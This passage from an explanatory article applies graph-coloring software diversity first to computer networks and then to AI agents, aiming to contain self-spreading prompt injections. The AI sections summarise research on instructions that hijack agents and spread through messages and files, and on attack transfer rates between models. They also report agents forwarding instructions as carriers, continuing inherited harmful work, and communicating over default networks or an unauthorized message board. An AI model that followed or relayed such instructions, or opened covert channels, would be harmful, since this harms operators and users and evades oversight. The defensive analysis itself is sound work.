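Zhang and colleagues simulated outbreaks on three real networks and a random graph. They compared their scheme with doing nothing and with a form of color flipping. The ratings below reflect both how many hosts the attackers compromised and how many of the other hosts stayed connected.

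| Network | Neighbors per host | Best second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook contacts | 52 | Cut more links | Rewiring best, coloring about the same as doing nothing |
| Enron e-mail | 16 | Cut more links | Rewiring best, coloring about the same as doing nothing |
| Random graph | 25 | Cut more links | Rewiring best, coloring barely better than doing nothing |
| Internet provider networks | 4.4 | Add as many links as step 1 cut | Similar infections for all, rewiring keeps most hosts connected |

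Coloring did badly in this comparison, but the simulated attackers were much stronger than a worm with one exploit. Between 10% and 30% of the hosts were compromised from the start, so the attackers had a foothold in every variant. They could also break into a neighbor running an unfamiliar variant with a probability between 12% and 48%, and then exploit that variant everywhere. Coloring can't do much against such attackers, while cutting links works against any attack that spreads along them.

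The extra cuts also make it hard to judge the scoring. No baseline cut the same number of links at random, so some of the benefit may come from having fewer links. It is also unclear how many links the best setting removes. For the Facebook network, the text describes cutting 60% of the links that remain after the first step, but the pseudocode cuts 60% of the number already cut. With five equally common variants, the first reading leaves about 32% of the original links and the second about 68%.

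Coloring had the highest cost in these tests, but that result depends on how Zhang and colleagues weight the changes. In the e-mail network, they count reinstalling one host as equal to changing about 16 links. That may be fair where a controller can change a rule in seconds. But links usually exist for a reason, and the simulation counts a host as connected if any path to it remains, so a client that can no longer reach its mail server may still count as connected.

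The two methods work well together, because coloring first leaves fewer links to cut.

### Who benefits and who pays

An owner who runs the same product as everyone else gets better support, fewer compatibility problems and staff who already know the software. The owner of an unusual variant gives up these advantages, and much of the protection the variant provides goes to other people.

Suppose the six hosts in the office belong to six different owners, and all run variant 1. Each year, one worm for variant 1 and one for variant 2 each try to enter at a random host, and every infection costs the host's owner $1,000. If host C switches to variant 2, its owner saves about $830 a year, and the other five save about $2,830 between them. If running the unusual variant costs C's owner $1,500 a year, the owner will keep variant 1, even though switching would reduce the office's infection costs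 by about $3,660 a year.

Neti and colleagues describe the net disadvantage of a product's popularity as the added risk of attack minus the benefits of sharing it. If the benefits grow faster than the risk, owners have no reason to leave the dominant product, even if switching is free. Nobody knew how large the two effects were in practice, so Neti and colleagues proposed measuring them in hacking contests. Teams would choose between two alternatives for each service, such as two mail servers, and could change their minds as attacks came in.

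A single operator can avoid the problem by paying for all the hosts and choosing their variants, so coloring fits most naturally in provider networks, cloud services and sensor fields. The operator also knows the links between hosts, or can discover them.

Assigning variants to individual hosts would require a current map of the links between many companies' machines, so a regulator could more easily limit a product's market share. Regulation can also work against diversity. Coffman and Gearhart warn that certification rules often depend on testing the exact compiled program, and the results don't apply to other variants.

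Protocols can make owners bear more of the common risk. Ethereum, a network whose members jointly maintain a financial ledger, requires owners of the computers that vote on new entries to put up a deposit. For certain violations of the voting rules, the penalty grows with the share of deposits that are involved in violations at about the same time. An owner who runs the most popular program therefore risks a larger loss if a bug in it causes the violation. However, the penalty does not depend on whether the computers involved are neighbors.

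### Where operators already mix variants

There seems to be no published case of an operator coloring a real network's link graph to contain worms, but researchers have continued to study the idea. *On achieving SDN controller diversity for improved network security using coloring algorithm* (Wang, Hu and Zhang, 2017) assigns variants to the controllers of a software-defined network to make it harder for a malicious controller to compromise its neighbors. The algorithm lowered the infection rate, but only in simulation. Operators do mix variants in practice, mostly by simpler rules.

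#### Name servers

The root name servers are the starting point for looking up Internet addresses by name. In the early 2000s, people worried that these servers depended too much on one program, BIND. *DNS Root Server System history* (Sheng, 2016) reports that RIPE NCC, which runs one of the 13 root servers, worked with NLnet Labs to develop another program, NSD, from scratch. This is a rare case of an operator helping to create a second variant instead of using what was available.

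The mix has grown since. Root Server Operators' *2025 External Diversity Report* (2025) lists four name-server programs, three operating systems and seven Linux distributions. Some operators also mix programs within their own service. B-Root (2021) announced that it was running both Knot and BIND to promote software diversity, and RIPE NCC's *K-root* page lists BIND, Knot and NSD.

Placement by links would add little here, because anyone can query any root server. Mixing programs mainly keeps the service available if one fails. In *Anyone running Knot?*, Finch (2014) reports sending ten queries to a single RIPE address and getting answers from all three programs. But an attacker with an exploit for one program could keep trying. If each query is equally likely to reach any of the three programs, ten attempts have a 98% chance of reaching the vulnerable one at least once.

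#### Ethereum clients

Ethereum's members can run any of several independently written programs, called clients. Entries in the ledger become final when voters with two-thirds of the deposits agree. If a client with more than a third of the deposits fails, the network can't finalize new entries. If a client with more than two-thirds accepts an invalid entry, the network may finalize it. Supporters of client diversity therefore ask voters to keep every client below a third of the deposits.

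This caps each client's share, and coloring the links between members wouldn't replace it. Members pass new entries to one another, so an entry that triggers a bug in one client can travel through members running other clients. It soon reaches every vulnerable member, whoever its neighbors are.

#### Two products in a row

The closest thing to coloring in regular use is a rule for devices connected in series. The US National Security Agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified program allows commercial products to protect classified data if two separate layers encrypt it. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, the two layers originally had to come from different vendors. The agency now also accepts two products from one vendor under certain conditions, if the vendor can prove that their code and encryption are sufficiently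 independent. Independence is a better test of a variant than the vendor's name, since products from different vendors can share code.

Some organizations apply the same principle to firewalls by placing products from two vendors in series, so an attacker has to get through both. This is less reliable than using one firewall, though, because traffic stops if either one fails.

These rules do depend on position, but they cover only a path with two devices. An administrator can follow them without an algorithm or a map of the network, which probably explains why they have spread further than graph coloring.

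### Updates that reach every host directly

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

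Each affected machine received the fault directly from CrowdStrike rather than from another machine, so it made no difference which hosts were neighbors. Macs and Linux machines didn't crash, so diversity did help, but only by reducing the share of hosts that ran the affected combination.

A planner who colors only by operating system or web server can overlook a shared channel. Two hosts may run different mail programs and still get updates from the same security company or be controlled by the same management tool. The tool that installs the variants is itself a shared channel, and an attacker who controls it can reach every host even if the coloring is perfect. Root Server Operators' *2026 External Diversity Report* (2026) lists deployment tools among the things that differ between operators, with Ansible, Jenkins, Puppet and Salt all in use.

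Sending updates in stages limits the damage from a faulty update without requiring a second product. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company announced after the outage that it would stage this kind of update. However, when an update fixes a security flaw, the hosts that receive it last stay open to attack for longer.

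Placement also helps an operator decide which hosts to update first. A router and its backup should be updated in different stages, so that a faulty update can't disable both before anyone notices. For the rest of the network, the operator can treat each stage as a variant that might fail and assign hosts to stages so that the remaining hosts stay connected if one stage fails.

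## Assigning AI models along the links between agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a browser, a file system or an e-mail account. Agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's messages and files. Language models can't reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions in text they read. An attacker can therefore write a message that makes an agent do something harmful and forward it to other agents, so the message spreads much like a computer worm.

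Coloring would mean giving linked agents different models, in the hope that an instruction that takes over one agent fails on the next. Agents take the place of hosts, models take the place of software variants, and two agents are linked if one reads what the other writes.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study of assigning models by position to limit spread. The case for doing so rests on calculation and on experiments designed for other purposes.

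### Studies that place or mix models for other reasons

*AgentsNet* (2025), a set of tests for teams of agents, includes a coloring task. Linked agents exchange messages, and each then tries to pick a group that none of its neighbors has picked. The score is the fraction of links that connect agents in different groups. The groups represent roles, such as coding or web search, not AI models, and the purpose is to avoid duplicate work.

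*Heterogeneous Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns models by position. It searches for a good network of models in which each model's output feeds into later ones. It estimates how much a model contributes by filling the positions at random many times and scoring every version. The systems it found beat 15 alternatives by 18.5% on average over 12 tasks. The score was task performance, but the search works with any score, so an operator could in principle use it to minimize the number of agents that a test instruction reaches.

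Other work mixes models but doesn't address where to place each one. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built teams of three "doctor" agents on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The mixed teams diagnosed cases better than single-vendor teams because they found diagnoses that the single-vendor teams missed. This benefit depends on models accepting good ideas from each other, but containment requires them to reject bad instructions from those same models, so a team that is good at diagnosis may still be easy to infect.

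### How far instructions spread

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading instruction on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. They ran 450 trials on each of five models. The full attack's success rate ranged from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. They multiplied these rates by an assumed five contacts per agent to estimate 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent.

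These two figures come from different models, and the five contacts are an assumption. They also measure infections per cycle of interaction, but an agent stays infected until somebody cleans it. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, Zhang and colleagues project that 95–97% of a network of 40,000 agents ends up infected, whichever of the five models the agents run.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an infected agent copies the instruction into the files it writes, and the instruction spreads when users exchange those files. The agents never contact one another directly. In simulations with 30 agents, the instruction reached between 60% and 100% of them. The spread was very uneven. Over half of infected agents (53%) infected no others, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections.

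False claims can spread in a similar way. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tracked them through a mixed team of six agents that repeatedly read one another's answers.

| Source | Network | New infections per infected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Five contacts each, all on the same model | 2.0–4.2 per cycle |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 30 agents linked by shared files, all on the same model | 1.3–2.1 at first |
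| Jamshidi | Six agents on different models | 1.08, or 1.21 with hubs |

There is less evidence of such outbreaks outside the laboratory. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found several attempts to start one on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no sign that any had spread very successfully. In their own chains of paired agents, an infected agent typically passed the instruction on in 55% of meetings, so the number of infected agents would grow if each had about two meetings. The same methods failed when agents communicated through a local imitation of Moltbook. The agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instruction.

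### What coloring could achieve

Let $k$ be the number of contacts per agent and $b$ the probability that an infected agent takes over a contact that runs the same model. Let $s$ be the share of same-model links and $t$ the transfer rate, here from one model to another. An infected agent then infects on average

$$R = kb\,[\,s + (1-s)\,t\,]$$

others, and the outbreak dies out if $R$ is below 1.

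With five contacts and a success rate of 0.84, $kb$ is 4.2. If $t$ is 0.2, $R$ is 4.2 with one model everywhere, 1.96 with three models placed at random and 0.84 with a proper coloring. Only the coloring brings $R$ below 1 and contains the spread. A proper coloring removes the first term in the brackets, which leaves $R = kbt$, so it contains the spread only if $t$ is below $1/4.2$, or about 0.24. If $t$ is 0.5, $R$ is still 2.1. For the early spread in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the same formula gives a limit on $t$ between 0.48 and 0.77.

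#### Instructions that don't adapt

The formula assumes that each infected agent passes on a version of the instruction that works best on that agent's own model. This may be roughly right if agents reword the instruction. But if they copy it exactly, it still works best on the model it was written for, and it can easily spread back to agents that run that model.

Suppose the network alternates between models A and B, and the attacker wrote the instruction for A. An infected A agent infects $kbt$ of its B contacts, and each of those infects $kb$ of its A contacts. The number of infections grows by a factor of $(kb)^2t$ over two steps, or $kb\sqrt{t}$ per step. For $t = 0.2$ the per-step factor is 1.88, so the outbreak continues despite the proper coloring.

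An operator can find the growth rate for any mix of models by making a table of how many agents of each model an infected agent of each model infects, then taking the table's largest eigenvalue. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does this for two kinds of agent with invented numbers. An infected agent infects, on average, 0.75 others of its own kind if it is the first kind and 0.45 if it is the second, so neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone. Because the two kinds also infect each other, infections grow by a factor of 1.09 per step.

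The table below shows this method applied to three models, assuming that each agent's contacts in the colored network are evenly split between the other two models.

| Arrangement | $t = 0.04$ | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Three models at random | 1.51 | 1.96 | 2.80 |
| Three models colored, instruction adapts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 2.10 |
| Three models colored, instruction stays the same | 0.64 | 1.55 | 2.69 |

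If the instruction stays the same, coloring contains it only when $t$ is below about 0.09. At $t = 0.5$, coloring works barely better than random placement.

#### Repeated attempts

An exploit for one web server always fails on different server software, but a model that refuses an instruction once may follow it later. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to three attempts instead of one, the success rate on Kimi-K2.5 rose from 22% to 40%. If the attempts were independent, it would have risen to 53%, so a refusal provides some lasting protection.

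This matters because infected agents keep trying to infect others. If agents meet new contacts in every cycle, an $R$ of 0.84 per cycle isn't low enough by itself to make the outbreak shrink. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, operators would also have to clean at least 46% of infected agents per cycle with coloring, compared with 66% with three models assigned at random and 81% with one model. Coloring makes cleaning more effective, but at their lower cleaning rate of 5%, about 92% of the agents would still end up infected.

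### How well attacks transfer between models

The transfer rate depends heavily on the kind of attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) automatically optimized strings of text to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The strings kept much of their effect on a larger Qwen model but had almost none on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If all attacks transferred this poorly between model families, coloring with models from different families would work well.

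Attacks in ordinary language transfer much better. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested whether attacks that hijacked a task on one model also worked on others. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5 transferred to the other models in 82.5% of cases. Those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1, which was easier to attack, transferred in only 39.1%.

| Attack | Developed on | Tried on | Transfer rate |
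|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 0.40–0.76 |
| Optimized strings | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03–0.16 |
| Optimized strings | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 0.05 |
| Persuasion | GPT-5 | Other models, average | 0.83 |
| Persuasion | DeepSeek-R1 | Other models, average | 0.39 |

A public competition showed the same difference between strong and weak models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 but succeeded in 25–64% of attempts on other weak models. An attacker with enough time and skill would therefore do best to develop an instruction on the most resistant model in the network. Attacks don't work every time even on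 the model they had already beaten, so the transfer rate from Opus 4.5 could be close to 1 or above it when measured relative to their success rate on Opus 4.5 itself.

Unlike these three studies, the AgentWorm trials tested instructions that spread, using the same fixed wording on all five models. With Minimax-M2.5 as the starting point, the success rates imply transfer rates between 0.48 and 0.93, well above what coloring could tolerate. The wording wasn't tuned to Minimax in particular, and an instruction tuned to it might transfer less.

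*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took between 109 and 4,002 test runs to find an instruction that worked on a given model, depending on the model. If such instructions don't transfer between models, an attacker has to repeat the search for each model in a mixed network. This is probably the best argument for coloring, but all agents ran the same model in every simulation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

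#### Using the most resistant model everywhere

Mixing in a weaker model can cost more than placement gains. Suppose agents have five contacts each, and the operator can choose between Minimax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5. If an instruction succeeds as often as in the AgentWorm trials, whichever model sends it, the numbers are:

| Arrangement | New infections per agent and cycle |
|---|---|
| Minimax everywhere | 4.2 |
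| Half of each, at random | 3.1 |
| Half of each, properly colored | 2.9 |
| Kimi everywhere | 2.0 |

The best result comes from a monoculture of the more resistant model. Papadopoulos and colleagues found even larger differences in resistance between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all their instructions to carry out a specific action, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Operators have to test a model's resistance because they can't infer it from the model's general ability. Even in a monoculture of a resistant model, one new instruction that beats the model can reach every agent.

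### Models with common training data or ancestry

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the small model can inherit the large one's exploitable flaws. The paper proposes judging the diversity of models by how much the attacks that break them differ, rather than by how the models were built. For coloring, a model and its distilled versions should count as one color until tests show otherwise.

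Models from different companies also have a lot in common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists similar architectures, overlapping training data such as the web archive Common Crawl, and similar fine-tuning methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was largest among the biggest and most accurate models, which operators would most like to use.

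These are errors on test questions, and agreement on a wrong answer doesn't mean that two models are vulnerable to the same attack. Some agreement also occurs by chance. If a question has four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time.

Experiments with groups of agents are more relevant. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested mixed teams on writing code, hiring and reviewing papers. The teams still amplified particular security flaws in code and spread an attacker's bias in hiring. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), one small Qwen model posted fabrications, and honest agents from several other model families came to believe some of them.

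In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), agents had to agree on names, and an agent could see another model family's convention without adopting it. A difference between models can therefore partly block a convention from spreading between agents.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) instead studied how one agent's preferences in judging other agents' work spread through a network. The preferences faded from step to step in a chain of agents that all ran DeepSeek, while every mix of models amplified them. But when all the DeepSeek agents were linked to one another, they amplified the preferences too, with a growth factor of 1.40 compared with 1.30 for a mix. The layout of the network may therefore explain part of the difference. Neither study involved agents passing on an instruction that takes over the agent reading it.

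### Agents that pass on an instruction without following it

In software, a host that resists an exploit normally stops it from spreading any further along that path, but an AI agent can refuse the harmful part of an instruction and still forward the text. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. In the AgentWorm trials, Kimi-K2.5 passed the instruction on 55% of the time, although the full attack succeeded only 40% of the time. When the researchers blocked the commands that the attack needed, the attack did no direct harm on any of the four models tested, but 70% of agents still passed it on, down from 76%.

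Carriers, which are agents that forward an instruction without following it, weaken a proper coloring because they can connect two agents that run the same model. In a chain of agents running models A, B and A, if the middle agent is a carrier, the last agent is as exposed as if it were linked directly to the first. The natural remedy is a distance-2 coloring, which also gives different models to agents two links apart, but it needs at least six models if any agent has five contacts.

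Even a distance-2 coloring helps only if carriers sometimes fail to pass the instruction on. Suppose every agent has five contacts and the network has no short loops, so 20 agents are two links away and 80 are three links away. With three models in a proper coloring, about ten of the 20 run the first agent's model. With six models in a distance-2 coloring, none of the 20 do, but 20 of the 80 agents three links away run it. The instruction has to pass through two carriers to reach those agents, instead of one.

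| Chance that a carrier passes it on | Same-model agents reached, three models | Same-model agents reached, six models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 55% | 5.5 | 6.1 |

At Kimi's rate of 55%, the larger number of agents three links away outweighs the extra carrier needed to reach them. Each carrier would create an average of 2.75 others among its five contacts, so the instruction could travel through the network without taking over any agent on the way. An operator who expects many carriers can't rely on keeping similar models far apart and has to stop agents from forwarding instructions.

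### Coordinators, shared channels and unknown links

Many systems have a coordinator that gives tasks to worker agents and collects their results. If the workers don't communicate with one another, two models are enough for a proper coloring, as with a mail server and its clients. Whether this coloring keeps an instruction from spreading depends almost entirely on the coordinator.

With 20 workers and the same success rate (0.84) and transfer rate (0.2) as before, an infected worker in a monoculture would cause on average about 13 further infections among the workers through the coordinator. If the coordinator runs a different model, the average falls to 0.5 when the instruction adapts to each agent, and to 2.7 when it stays the same and the attacker wrote it for the workers' model. The unchanged instruction would be contained only if it succeeded on the coordinator less than about 6% of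 the time. The operator should therefore give the coordinator the most resistant model available, even if that model is too expensive for the workers.

A bottleneck in the links between agents can limit the spread of an infectious instruction without any change of model. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran teams of six coding agents. Far fewer agents adopted the instruction when the first infected agent could reach the others only through one teammate than when it could contact all of them directly. The instructions they tested had evolved in fully linked teams, so other instructions might pass through a bottleneck more easily.

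In a group chat, every agent reads every other agent, so the links form a complete graph and it makes no difference which agent runs which model. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) calculate that one compromised agent can start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even if all ten run the frontier model that best resisted such attacks in an existing benchmark. With ten readers, an attack success rate just above 10% is enough.

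Agents can also fail together without infecting one another. Wang and Saxena showed three models from different developers a fake headline about a company whose stock the models held. All three sold the entire position. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, one headline caused a crash in every run. Changing which agents ran which model would not have helped, because each agent read the headline directly. Mixing these three models would not have helped either, because all three reacted the same way.

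The map of links may also be incomplete, because a planner would draw no links between agents on separate tasks, yet such agents can sometimes communicate. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 ways of running agents on separate test tasks. In one common setup, two agents in separate containers could exchange data over a network that the software had created by default. The same kind of connection failed in another setup that gave each task its own network. The paper also cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 participants, mostly working on separate tasks, used an unauthorized message board.

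Such links matter even if agents rarely start anything harmful themselves. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks. When they inherited unfinished harmful work written by a modified Qwen model, they continued it in 40–95% of cases.

### Links and models that change

Agents can form new links within minutes, whenever one asks another for help or opens another's file. If each agent keeps meeting others at random, even a perfect coloring soon does no better than assigning models at random.

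Files create links between agents that outlast the conversation around them. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps. A planner coloring such a network would have to know, before a file exists, which agents will read it.

An operator can avoid this problem by choosing which agent reads each file instead of which model each agent runs. When a task comes with a file, the system could give the task only to an agent whose model differs from that of the file's author. With three equally common models, about two-thirds of the agents would still qualify. The system would also need to record where copied text came from, because a file can contain an instruction from an earlier author.

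A provider may also replace the model behind a product name without telling its customers, and two products with different names may use the same model. Either could leave many linked agents running the same model, even though the coloring looks proper and no setting has changed. Pinning the exact version helps where the provider allows it, and an operator who runs open-weight models on its own machines controls the version completely. Otherwise, the operator could regularly send every agent the same harmless test instructions and compare which ones each agent follows. This would also measure the transfer rate, which matters more than the model's name.

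### What makes agents easier to manage than hosts

Switching a mail server to another variant means reinstalling it, but changing an agent's model can be as simple as changing a setting. Zhang and colleagues ran all five models on the same unmodified version of OpenClaw. An operator could therefore recolor a network of agents far more often than a network of computers. However, models differ in price and ability, and the operator has to check that each agent still does its job after a switch.

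Changing the model doesn't necessarily clean an infected agent, because the instruction may remain in its files. In all 90 AgentWorm trials, the instruction was still there after five restarts. But a resistant model may remove it. When Papadopoulos and colleagues placed an instruction in the main instruction file of an agent that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent deleted the instruction and warned the next agent. An operator could therefore run each agent on a resistant model from time to time.

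Often one operator also owns all the agents and decides which of them may communicate, as with a team of coding agents or the networks Feng and colleagues construct. The operator then knows the intended links and doesn't have to persuade separate owners to pay for diversity. On an open network such as Moltbook, no single operator controls both the agents and their links.

The same control allows other defenses, some of which take less work than coloring. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions. The warning stopped almost all spread, even after they tried to evolve instructions that could overcome it. Zhang and colleagues got a weaker result with warnings taken from public OpenClaw templates and guides. The strictest warning reduced the attack's average success rate on four models from 65% to 37%.

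With five contacts, a 37% chance of infecting each one still gives 1.85 new infections per cycle, but coloring would then have fewer infections to prevent. It could contain the spread at transfer rates up to 0.54 if the instruction adapts, or about 0.38 if it stays the same. The rates implied by the AgentWorm trials were mostly higher, so the combination might still fail against that attack.

Isolation worked better than any warning. OpenClaw has a setting that confines an agent's tools to a temporary environment and discards changes to its instruction files when the session ends. The AgentWorm attack failed in every trial with this setting on, whichever model the agent ran. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues checked had it switched on.
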